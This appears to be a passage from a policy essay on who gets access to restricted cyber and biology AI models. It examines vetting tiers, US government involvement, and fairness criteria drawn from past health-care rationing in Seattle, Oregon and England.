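| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
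| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue has become less valuable as OpenAI has released stronger models. In August, Blue eased the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI then counted among its frontier models, but it now changes nothing on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has also become stricter about individuals. In August it offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. Now only businesses can apply for Red, although OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception. An independent researcher therefore cannot apply for OpenAI's specialised cyber models, whereas Anthropic's Defense Access includes Mythos.

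When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, it required even organisations with Red approval to get separate approval for the model (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). OpenAI must first verify their security setup. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI began with a select group of Red customers and plans to include the rest later. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities Critical under its own safety framework, after rating those of GPT-5.6-Cyber only High. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

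### Controls after approval

After most organisations are approved, an administrator still has to assign the new access to particular staff or to a separate workspace within the account, so approval does not automatically give every employee a model with weaker safeguards. Even after access is assigned, OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and users of Codex, its coding agent, have to turn it on before sending a request.

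Anthropic enforces its user limits automatically. In its developer console, every administrator of an organisation counts towards the limit of 75 or 25. If the total exceeds the limit, all of the organisation's workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. A company with 26 administrators would exceed the Specialized Access limit before adding any testers.

Other controls make stolen accounts less useful. Anthropic requires organisations in the upper two tiers to turn off API keys in the console, and will stop accepting them for Defense Access on 15 December. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to log in with hardware security keys, which are small physical devices. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. These controls would not hinder a tester who passed every check and later turned to crime.

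Detecting that tester depends on monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Cyber Verification Program also normally requires that people can review what the automated monitors flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not support such reviews yet, so only customers with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. Anthropic is developing an alternative that would run automated monitoring on data held in the customer's own storage.

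Neither filters nor monitors can distinguish an honest tester from a criminal by the request alone, because the difference is whether the owner of the system being tested has given permission. Both companies require this permission, but their published rules rely largely on users to confirm that they have it. Anthropic also forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

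Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can remove an organisation for serving customers without permission. By default, approved organisations may use the programme only for their own security, and a firm that wants to use it for clients must apply again for each service. Either the firm's staff can use the model and give clients only finished work that they have reviewed, or clients can use a defensive product that does not let them direct the model or see its raw output. OpenAI has a similar default, but according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, approved partners can build its cyber models into security products and services.

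Google takes part in Anthropic's schemes as both a user and a seller. It was one of the first Glasswing partners, and businesses can use Claude models through its cloud service. Anthropic still decides whom to approve. Approved customers must link their Google Cloud project to Anthropic's portal, accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Google has also benefited from OpenAI's restricted models. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google.

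### Restricted models for biology

In biology, OpenAI puts more weight on the applicant's institution. It launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, on 16 April. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers.

OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, lists three criteria. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It must have strong governance, including procedures for reporting misconduct and a named person accountable for safety. It must also control access tightly and give it only to staff with an approved need. The person who submits the form then completes a government ID check and provides basic information about the business.

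OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two access tiers for successful applicants. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology, and a limited set of organisations in it can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Discovery users have an older model. It apparently treats the more demanding review for the Research tier as a partial substitute for close monitoring.

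Laboratories at US universities can apply under a separate plan, the Rosalind Academic Plan. The lead scientist applies, and the laboratory gets free seats. The plan does not include access through the API, so a laboratory cannot build the model into its own software. One laboratory's approval does not cover others at the same university. A laboratory outside the United States cannot use this plan, and its institution would need a business agreement with OpenAI.

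OpenAI has two further schemes for biology. Under Rosalind Biodefense, which it announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it pays for trusted developers to use the model to build defences against biological threats. It also offers a less restricted version of its ordinary services to selected institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

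Anthropic's equivalent is its Life Sciences Verification Program. It is separate from the cyber programme, and approval for one does not remove the other's filters, so a company that does both kinds of work has to apply to both. Approved users get Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A researcher without approval therefore loses little on scientific work in general, but may be unable to do the tasks that the filters block.

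Approvals in the life sciences programme expire after a standard term of 365 days, or about 182 days for high-risk access, according to *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026). Expiry makes Anthropic review approvals that may have been mistakes or that staff changes have made unsafe, but researchers could lose access in the middle of a project.

### Academic access after approval

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, studied whether researchers can use the access that such programmes award. A university may have its own rules on security, contracts and student participation, so a scientist who has won access to a model may still need the university's permission to use it. Lavinda calls the gap between winning access and being authorised to use it the "authorization gap".

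On 19 September 2026, Lavinda collected the public documents of 15 programmes for academic or non-profit researchers. Ten qualified for the study because they offered AI models or AI computing, named such researchers as eligible, published their terms, and were accepting applications or planned to. AI companies ran six, a US public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three. Most give out free credits, seats or computing time, which are scarce but not especially dangerous. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is the clear exception. The study is therefore better evidence of how programmes give access than of how they screen for danger.

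Lavinda wrote a codebook of ten questions, tested it on three programmes, revised it once and then made no further changes. All ten programmes were then coded twice with help from AI models, each time without reference to the other set of answers. In both codings, nine programmes stated at least one condition of eligibility, six did not state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. The number of awards a programme has made does not show whether anybody benefited.

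The passes agreed much less on questions that required interpretation. Lavinda measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Agreement on the duration of access was perfect (κ = 1). The two passes matched for five of the ten programmes on whether a researcher could go from the award to the intended use without further action by an institution. Chance alone would have produced about 3.1 matches, so κ was (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.28. The coders found no clear path in eight programmes in one pass and in nine in the other, but both totals include cases that they marked only as possible or unclear.

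Lavinda reports these disagreements and gives ranges. But two passes with AI models may contain the same misreadings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. This matters little for simple facts that anyone can check, such as a missing end date.

Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements, such as an action that only the researcher's university could take, but found only three across the ten programmes in each pass. The programmes were mostly clear about who could get in but vague about what happened after admission, including who was responsible for the people a researcher added.

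The other half of the study followed a single award at one US university. Lavinda had received a 25-seat workspace for a research team, and the university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted data, and what approval that would need. The system created a ticket, but after eighteen days nobody had given a substantive answer, and the university still had not replied when Lavinda published the study.

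This is a single case, so it doesn't establish how common such delays are, and Lavinda was both the researcher and the person waiting. But it shows that an allocator can count an award as a success even when the recipient cannot use it as planned. The delay may also use up part of a fixed-term approval. Universities with an established process for reviewing AI tools will probably lose less time, so equal awards can lead to unequal access.

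### The US government's role

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer would be able to ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". It could also work with the government to choose which partners would get early access.

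The clause gives officials a role in choosing users as well as testing models. Another provision directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Trump cited the president's general powers under the Constitution and federal law as legal authority for the order. A voluntary framework needs little more, because a developer can decline to take part. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. It also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so an organisation that officials leave off a list of trusted partners could not use the order to sue them.

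The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order did not define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out. The review period was a compromise. Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day period because he worried it would hold back innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

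On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the ban on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban was compulsory and relied on the bureau's power to control exports of sensitive technology, not on the executive order. The Brennan Center notes that the order had given the Commerce Department only a consultative role in testing models, and that this testing could not have started by 12 June.

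The government next asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, according to the company. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone, but on 26 June it offered only a preview to a small group of trusted partners. It said it had told the government who was taking part, but did not say that officials had chosen the partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. Neither OpenAI nor Altman cited any law that required the company to agree. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both OpenAI's statement and Altman's.

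The government then loosened both restrictions. It lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026). For Mythos 5, Anthropic announced only that it had restored access for "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began.

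The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concludes that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never explicitly authorised. It argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models off the market. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear. OpenAI had discussed its plans with the government beforehand, and a company may accept a short delay to keep good relations. The think tank acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its strongest evidence is the approval in July because, whatever the executive order says, a company that waits for officials to approve a launch is behaving as though it needs a licence.

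In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The government's role in choosing users has continued to grow since then. On 21 August Anthropic said it was still working with the government to expand access to Mythos through Glasswing, with a focus on those who protect critical infrastructure. In October Anthropic gave the government a regular role in reviewing applications for Specialized Access. That arrangement resembles the trusted-partner clause, but Anthropic's rules do not cite the order or any other legal basis for it, or describe what officials look for in an applicant.

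## Which reasons for granting or refusing access are acceptable

An applicant for restricted access may be accepted or refused because of a security certificate, the age of a company or the number of people who depend on its software. For part of June 2026, nationality could also decide the outcome. Under Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition, people refused for such a reason should still be able to agree that it bears on the decision. This condition is hard to apply in the abstract, but attempts to ration health care in Seattle, Oregon and England give a better idea of which reasons meet it.

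### Social worth in Seattle

In 1960 doctors in Seattle began fitting patients with a tube in the forearm that let them connect to an artificial kidney week after week. People who would otherwise have died of kidney failure could stay alive for as long as they had access to a machine. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center had only three machines, and treatment cost about $15,000 a year for each patient. Doctors screened out candidates they considered medically unsuitable, and a committee of seven citizens then chose among the rest.

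Alexander (1962) described the committee in *Life* magazine. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon, and the doctors admitted they had no guidelines to offer them. The members drew up their own list of factors, including age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, education and occupation. Alexander used their recollections to reconstruct a meeting with five candidates for two places. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in church work. The housewife pointed out that a chemist and an accountant were better educated. The labour leader considered how easily a candidate's widow would find a new husband. They chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

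*The Evolving Ethics of Dialysis in the United States* (Butler, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2016) reports that critics accused the committee of applying narrow, white, middle-class values. An article in the UCLA Law Review called the Pacific Northwest "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Thoreau never married and spent two years writing in a cabin by a pond, so he would have done badly on most of the committee's factors.

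To rank civilians by their contribution to society, the committee had to choose one group's idea of a contribution, and a patient who lived by another idea had no reason to accept the result. The committee's approach does have a serious defence, because saving those who will do the most for others may seem reasonable when only some people can live. Army doctors do something similar when they give priority to soldiers who can return to battle. But Butler and colleagues point out that soldiers have a shared goal, which civilians with different values lack.

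The labour leader wanted candidates with religion and large families because they seemed less likely to give up on a harsh treatment and a strict diet. That is a medical reason, since a patient who gave up would die and waste a place, but nobody had checked whether churchgoers kept to the diet better than anyone else. The state official admitted that the committee was making life-or-death decisions "on a virtually intuitive basis". A committee with a relevant aim can therefore adopt an irrelevant criterion if nobody asks for evidence that the two are connected.

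Two of the committee's other debates also arise over access to AI. The committee accepted only residents of Washington state, reasoning that their taxes had supported the research behind the treatment. One member conceded that this was arbitrary, "but we had to start somewhere". The lawyer asked what to do if a rich person offered to finance the whole programme in return for a place. The money might have saved other patients, but the rest of the committee would not consider such an offer.

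In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to people with kidney failure, which removed the need to choose among patients. The medical profession has since rejected Seattle's main criterion. In *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), the American Medical Association tells doctors to consider urgency, the likelihood and duration of benefit, and the change in quality of life, and rules out social worth. Social factors still count, though, in places where dialysis is scarce. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes guidelines for South Africa's Western Cape that patients, lawyers, ethicists and laypeople helped to write. They sort candidates into three categories by medical and social factors, mainly to find those who will do well after a transplant, because the province cannot afford to keep people on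 dialysis indefinitely. Daniels and Sabin's conditions thus do not produce a fixed list of forbidden topics. Whether a social factor is acceptable depends on whether it predicts the outcome or merely expresses approval of the patient.

### Disability in Oregon

Oregon ranked treatments to try to avoid judging individuals. It wanted to extend Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for poor people, to everyone below the federal poverty level. To afford this, it planned to pay only for treatments above a line on the list. The US Department of Health and Human Services refused permission on 3 August 1992 because it found that the ranking discriminated against people with disabilities.

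The problem began with a telephone survey in which Oregon asked residents about quality of life in different states of health. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the department's explanation that people without a disability systematically underrate the lives of people who have it. Oregon's commission had found that people who had experienced a health problem thought it less severe than people who had not. The state's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect on its prioritized list of services. But when the state's analysts replaced every survey value with a constant 0.5, more than 120 services moved at least 30 places, and one moved 161.

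The department also objected to Oregon's treatment of liver disease. The state would have paid for a transplant for cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, unless alcoholism had caused it. The department found no medical basis for this exception, such as a lower success rate, so it concluded that Oregon was refusing people simply because they were alcoholics. The law treated alcoholism as a disability. As a lawful alternative, the department suggested Medicare's approach, which was to pay for these transplants when the patient had enough social support to get through alcohol rehabilitation. This condition concerns the risk that could justify a refusal, and a patient can meet it.

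The department did not object to rationing itself. It said Oregon could consider, for example, the cost of procedures or any neutral factor that did not particularly exclude disabled people. Oregon revised the plan and won approval in March 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care* reported that the plan would cover treatments down to line 568 and insure another 120,000 people.

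The argument over disability continued for decades. In its *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022), the National Council on Disability complained that Oregon was still using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which the council considers discriminatory. Federal officials have told the state to phase out the waiver behind the list by 1 January 2027. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update*, the state will have to sort services into federal categories and decide which to cover.

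### Stated criteria at NICE

NICE still uses QALYs, but it also publishes the moral judgements that limit their use. A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year at half that quality as 0.5, so a drug that gives a patient four years at half quality produces two QALYs. NICE compares each new treatment with the next best alternative and divides the extra cost by the extra QALYs. A drug that costs £64,000 more than the alternative and produces two more QALYs costs £32,000 per QALY gained.

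For years NICE generally looked for a figure no higher than £20,000 to £30,000. NICE says its range for medicines is now £25,000 to £35,000, so the drug in the example now falls within it. NICE already recommended 91% of the treatments it evaluated, about 70 a year, and expects the change to add three to five.

NICE also gives extra weight to severe illness. Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues explain in *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines* that NICE measures the future health that patients stand to lose, compared with other people of the same age and sex. If the loss is large enough, it multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7. With the higher weight, a drug that costs £51,000 per QALY counts as costing £30,000. OHE's *NICE’s severity modifier* observes that people broadly accept severity as an important consideration, which is what the relevance condition requires.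 But *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* criticises NICE for giving little explanation of how it chose the size of the weights.

Some of NICE's other judgements address the problems in Seattle and Oregon. *Our principles* states that NICE does not change its usual approach because a condition is stigmatised or because patients may have caused it by their own behaviour. NICE may consider behaviour that is likely to continue and make a treatment less effective, which is close to the federal answer on liver transplants. It also rejects the "rule of rescue", the wish to save an identifiable person at any cost, because the money would come from other patients who cannot be identified. An AI allocator faces a similar temptation to approve requests, because a refused applicant can complain in public while the possible victims of a bad approval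 are unknown.

None of this fully answers the objection from disability. If a year of a disabled person's life counts as 0.7 of a QALY, saving that person's life still produces fewer QALYs than saving someone else's. NICE tells its committees to consider more than costs and benefits, but leaves them to judge how to correct for this.

The reason for the new threshold is also open to question. The government told NICE to raise it under a trade deal that spared British drug exports from US tariffs for three years, according to the BMJ Group (2026). NICE said the aim was to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy. A patient who loses treatment to fund more expensive drugs for others could reasonably object that exports have nothing to do with medical need. An analysis in The BMJ estimated that the deal would divert about £45 billion from other care and cause 229,000 excess deaths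 by 2036. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* argues that this estimate counts the costs of the new medicines but not their health benefits, and that governments may legitimately weigh health against economic growth.

The reply is a strong argument against the estimate of deaths, but tariffs are still not a health reason. A government may have good grounds for the bargain, but it should then defend it as economic policy. Similarly, an AI allocator can apply sound criteria consistently while someone outside changes the threshold for trade or diplomatic reasons.

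### A basic rule for approval

NICE has a measure of what it wants to produce. An allocator that controls a dangerous capability needs some equivalent, and the simplest compares the expected benefit of an approval with its expected harm. Let *p* be the chance that the applicant will misuse the model, *B* the benefit if the applicant uses it well, and *H* the harm that access adds if the applicant misuses it. The allocator should approve when

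(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, which is the same as *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

The ratio *H*/*B* takes the place of *k*, the relative weight of a wrongful approval, so if *B* is 1 and *H* is 999, the threshold is again 1 in 1,000. If an applicant has a 1 in 2,000 chance of misuse, the expected benefit is almost 1 and the expected harm is about 0.5, so the allocator should approve. At 1 in 500, the expected harm is about 2, which exceeds the expected benefit, so the allocator should refuse.

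*H* includes only the harm that access adds. Suppose a criminal could do 1,000 units of damage with the model and 1 unit with older tools, so *H* is 999. A rival company then sells a nearly equal model to anyone who pays, and the criminal could do 901 units of damage with it. The first company's approval now adds only 99 units, and the threshold rises to 1 in 100. If the rival's model were just as dangerous, *H* would be zero and the risk of misuse would no longer be a reason to refuse anybody.

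An allocator therefore has to keep recalculating *H*. Anthropic and the Stimson Center both expected other developers to have comparable models within about a year, so a refusal that was right in April may be wrong by the following spring, even if the applicant hasn't changed.

The benefit may shrink as well, because an honest applicant could also use the rival's model. If *B* falls to 0.1 and *H* to 99.9, the threshold is still 1 in 1,000, although the decision matters less. The case for approval gets stronger only if *H* falls by a larger proportion than *B*. That could easily happen if the substitute is an open model that criminals will use but a bank's security rules forbid. A rival that vets its users just as strictly hardly reduces *H*, so the availability of the capability from other companies is a good reason to approve only when criminals can get it from them.

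The rule has the weakness that Badano found in cost-effectiveness analysis, because it sets benefits to some people against harms to others. Much of *B* goes to the applicant and its customers, while *H* may fall on people who have nothing to do with either. No one knows *p* to within one part in 1,000, either. The rule still helps separate acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones. In a decision about danger, the allocator should not use a criterion that doesn't help it estimate *p*, *B* or *H*. If a criterion is meant to predict one of them, the cases of Seattle and Oregon show that the allocator should also ask whether there is evidence for the prediction and whether it could measure that quantity directly.

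### The criteria companies use

Anthropic's estimate that a major attack on most of its new Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people is relevant to *B*. But it measures how many people depend on a partner, and the allocator needs to know how much access would reduce the risk to those people. NICE avoids this mistake by comparing each treatment with the next best alternative. Suppose a telephone company has 100 million customers and an excellent security team, and access would cut its yearly risk of a major attack from 1% to 0.9%. On average that spares 100,000 people a year. Access might help a firm whose software serves 2 million hospital patients more, by cutting its risk from 10% to 4% and sparing 120,000. The word "affect" also covers anything from a lost phone signal to a death, and Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it made the estimate.

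Reviewers can check certificates and track record, as Anthropic does, which makes it harder for an application to succeed because it is well written. The Seattle committee lacked this protection because it relied on case histories written by the patients' own doctors, some of whom wrote better than others.

A testing certificate, however, mainly shows skill, which raises both *B* and *H*, since a skilled tester who turns to crime can do more damage than a clumsy one. Background checks and client references tell the allocator more about *p*. Requiring small testing firms to have been registered for at least a year is weaker still. It stops criminals who have just set up a company, but not those who planned ahead or bought an old one, and it turns away honest firms less than a year old. Anthropic reduces this unfairness by waiving the rule for firms with a recognised credential.

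When OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", it comes closer to the Seattle committee than any other allocator does, because both ask what a person will contribute to others. But OpenAI asks about a contribution to security, the purpose of the programme, much as an army doctor asks who can fight. A maintainer whose code runs in thousands of products offers more benefit than somebody who wants to test a home network, and a fair-minded applicant could accept that. However, the phrase is so vague that a reviewer could use it to hide a preference for a famous security vendor over an unknown researcher with a better record of repairing flaws. OpenAI could prevent this by naming the evidence it counts, such as flaws repaired or the number of systems that rely on the applicant's code.

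Ability to pay is not relevant to any of the three quantities. Anthropic offers its Cyber Verification Program only on paid plans, and a company may fairly charge to cover the cost of running a service. A payment record may also help to trace a user. But volunteers who maintain open-source software and small utilities with no security budget are among the applicants who would gain most from access. Excluding them for lack of money repeats a decision in Alexander's reconstruction of the Seattle committee, where the banker proposed ruling out a woman who lived too far away to travel for treatment because her husband could not afford to move the family. Subsidies such as OpenAI's meet this objection better than a change in the criteria would. OpenAI also does not let a purchase guarantee access, which is roughly the answer the Seattle committee gave about the rich donor.

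Existing commercial ties are harder to judge because they combine a good reason with a bad one. A company that has watched a customer use its models responsibly for two years has evidence about *p*, but it also has an interest in pleasing a large customer. To separate the two, the allocator could ask whether it would give the same credit to an applicant with an equally clean record at a rival company. If it wouldn't, it is rewarding the applicant for being a customer. The same question could be asked of Anthropic's decision to move existing Glasswing members into its highest tier.

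OpenAI's minimum age of 18 for individuals keeps out some talented teenagers who find flaws as a hobby. But a company has good reason to want users it can hold to a contract. The exclusion is also temporary, and everyone is under 18 for the same number of years, so the rule does not permanently favour one group over another.

An applicant's region affects *p* if the allocator can't check the company register there, or knows that the courts won't pursue a user who breaks the terms. Failure to check a register, though, may reflect the allocator's lack of effort more than any danger from the applicant. Limiting a scheme to one country because the paperwork is simpler is a matter of convenience. This may be acceptable for a pilot, as requiring Washington residence was for a two-year dialysis trial, but it becomes harder to defend as a scheme grows.

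### The security case for excluding foreign nationals

The US order of June 2026 based access on nationality. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes the order, which suspended access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. The stated reasons were that such technology is important to national security and that adversaries might exploit a flaw in the safeguards.

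National origin also shaped the first relaxation of the order. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions. That headline and the headline of Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) both describe the recipients as American.

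There are reasonable security grounds for considering nationality. Some governments attack foreign computer systems and can press their own citizens and companies to help. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. American courts may be unable to reach a user abroad, so the threat of prosecution deters less. Reviewers may also find foreign records harder to check. Each of these points concerns *p*, and a fair-minded foreigner could recognise them as relevant.

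Whether a country's misuse rate justifies banning its applicants depends on what else the allocator can learn about them. Suppose 1 in 500 applicants from some country would misuse a model, and the allocator refuses anyone whose chance of misuse is above 1 in 1,000. If it knew only their nationality, it would refuse them all. But suppose it also has a check that 10% of the applicants who would misuse the model pass, along with 90% of the others. Of 5,000 applicants, 10 would misuse the model, and on average one of them passes, along with 4,491 of the others. The chance of misuse among those who pass is about 1 in 4,500, so the allocator should approve them.

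The best argument for considering nationality is that spies are better prepared than ordinary criminals to pass background checks. If half of the dishonest applicants pass, there are five among about 4,500 successful ones, or roughly 1 in 900, and the allocator should again refuse the whole group. This argument is strongest for the most dangerous capabilities, which a hostile state would try hardest to obtain. But an intelligence service that can defeat background checks can probably also get around a nationality rule by recruiting an American or operating through a company registered in Delaware.

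The June order also went much further than this argument justifies. It treated a Canadian bank's security team like a Chinese military contractor, even though it was meant to address adversaries. It shut out foreign engineers at Anthropic whom the company already knew and who might live under American law, but its wording did not cover a US citizen living beyond the reach of American courts. If the problem was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, an American criminal could exploit it as easily as a foreign one.

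The government could reply that it was acting in an emergency, had no time to sort friendly countries from hostile ones, and lifted the controls within three weeks. Urgency can excuse a crude rule for a few days, but it is a weaker excuse for how officials relaxed the controls on 26 June, two weeks later. By then they had time to consider particular organisations, and they still began with American ones.

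Federal officials told Oregon to stop using alcoholism as a stand-in for the risk that a transplant would fail, and to look at that risk directly. Their answer suggests a better approach for an AI allocator, which could ask who owns and controls an organisation, whether a government can compel it to hand over the tool, where its staff will use the model, and which courts could punish misuse. The allocator would still exclude some applicants because of where they live, but it would let in the Canadian bank and catch a foreign agency that operates through an American company.

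Anthropic appears closer to this approach than the June order was. It lists no nationality requirement for applicants to its Cyber Verification Program. Nationality may still matter at the highest tier, because the US government takes part in every review there.

### Objections from allies and excluded countries

Rieger wrote in the Canadian technology press that the order had "sent shockwaves through tech" (*US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, 2026). Allied countries complain mainly about dependence. A hospital or bank that builds its defences around an American model needs to know it will still have the model next month, and the order showed that the US government could withdraw it overnight. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at a G7 summit soon afterwards, but according to RUSI's commentary, they did not discuss the order.

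The commentary predicts that such restrictions will encourage countries to build their own models. It cites a European Commission package on "technological sovereignty" and a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, that plans to build a fully sovereign British model. It also predicts that poorer countries will rely more on open models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

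These examples show that other countries have alternatives, but not that the June order drove anyone to them. The commentary's Latin American example, Latam-GPT, dates from February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to the commentary, probably no country can achieve full independence. Still, if exclusion speeds up the spread of capable open models, it will reduce *H* and weaken the grounds for exclusion. The United States would then have less control over who uses such tools, and its allies would have less reason to trust it.

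This argument appeals to American self-interest, so a government could set it aside if it thought the security gain large enough. Excluded countries have a separate complaint. If only Americans can use AI models that find software flaws, foreigners are left with much of the risk and little of the protection. Attackers who obtain such a model can use it against a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Chicago, and the Nairobi hospital may have fewer people to repair its systems. By contrast, when Seattle reserved dialysis for residents of Washington state, patients in neighbouring states lost a chance of treatment, but the machines did not put them in greater danger.

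The tax argument behind Seattle's rule also applies poorly here. Washington residents had paid for the university research that made dialysis possible. Anthropic is a private company with customers around the world, so foreigners have helped pay for its models too. A government owes its own citizens special protection, and can fairly ask that defenders of American hospitals get help early. That supports giving them some priority, but not disregarding the safety of foreign hospitals.

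Keeping foreigners out does not reliably protect Americans, because Americans use foreign software. Most of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own. If a German company maintains code that runs in American power stations, refusing it access leaves those power stations less safe. When Anthropic admitted these organisations, it said it intended to extend the programme's geographical reach much further, which makes sense for this reason.

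Foreign governments will want access for their own cybersecurity agencies, which protect hospitals and elections but may also spy on journalists or political opponents. Even with a list of allies, the allocator would have to decide which governments it can trust, and reconsider when one of them changes. A researcher who works under a distrusted government may be honest and still be unable to prove that officials will never demand the tool. Refusing that researcher can be justified if the danger is great enough, but the allocator should say that the reason is the government's power over the researcher, not suspicion of the researcher's intentions.

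## Choosing among applicants when more qualify than can be served

Even with sound criteria, 40 applicants may qualify when only ten can have access. Computing power is one resource that can run short, and Anthropic already rations it among individual subscribers. Those on its Max and Ultra plans can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models, after which they must buy credits or switch to another model.

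In 2020, American states had to share out remdesivir, one of the first antiviral drugs for COVID-19. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* found public protocols for 33 states. Some states sent the drug to the hospitals that requested it, or to those that requested it first. Others used formulas based on how many COVID-19 patients each hospital had.

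### Queues and prices

First come, first served is easy to run and explain, but it favours people who hear about a scheme early and can apply quickly. *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2022) reports that many health systems resorted to it during the pandemic, and that it tends to disadvantage people who already have trouble getting care. With restricted AI, a security vendor with a compliance department could apply on the day a scheme opens, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software might not hear of it for a month. A queue also rewards people who apply before they need the tool, just to hold a place.

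An allocator could sell the places instead. The economist Tayfun Sönmez's *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A company that values access at £50,000 should bid that amount, since it could miss a place it would have been glad to buy if it bid less, and could end up paying more than £50,000 if it bid more. New Zealand used this method to sell radio spectrum in 1989 and 1990. One bidder offered NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, because that was the next bid and the government had set no minimum price. Bidders can also collude to keep the price down, and a seller can push it up with a fake bid just below the highest.

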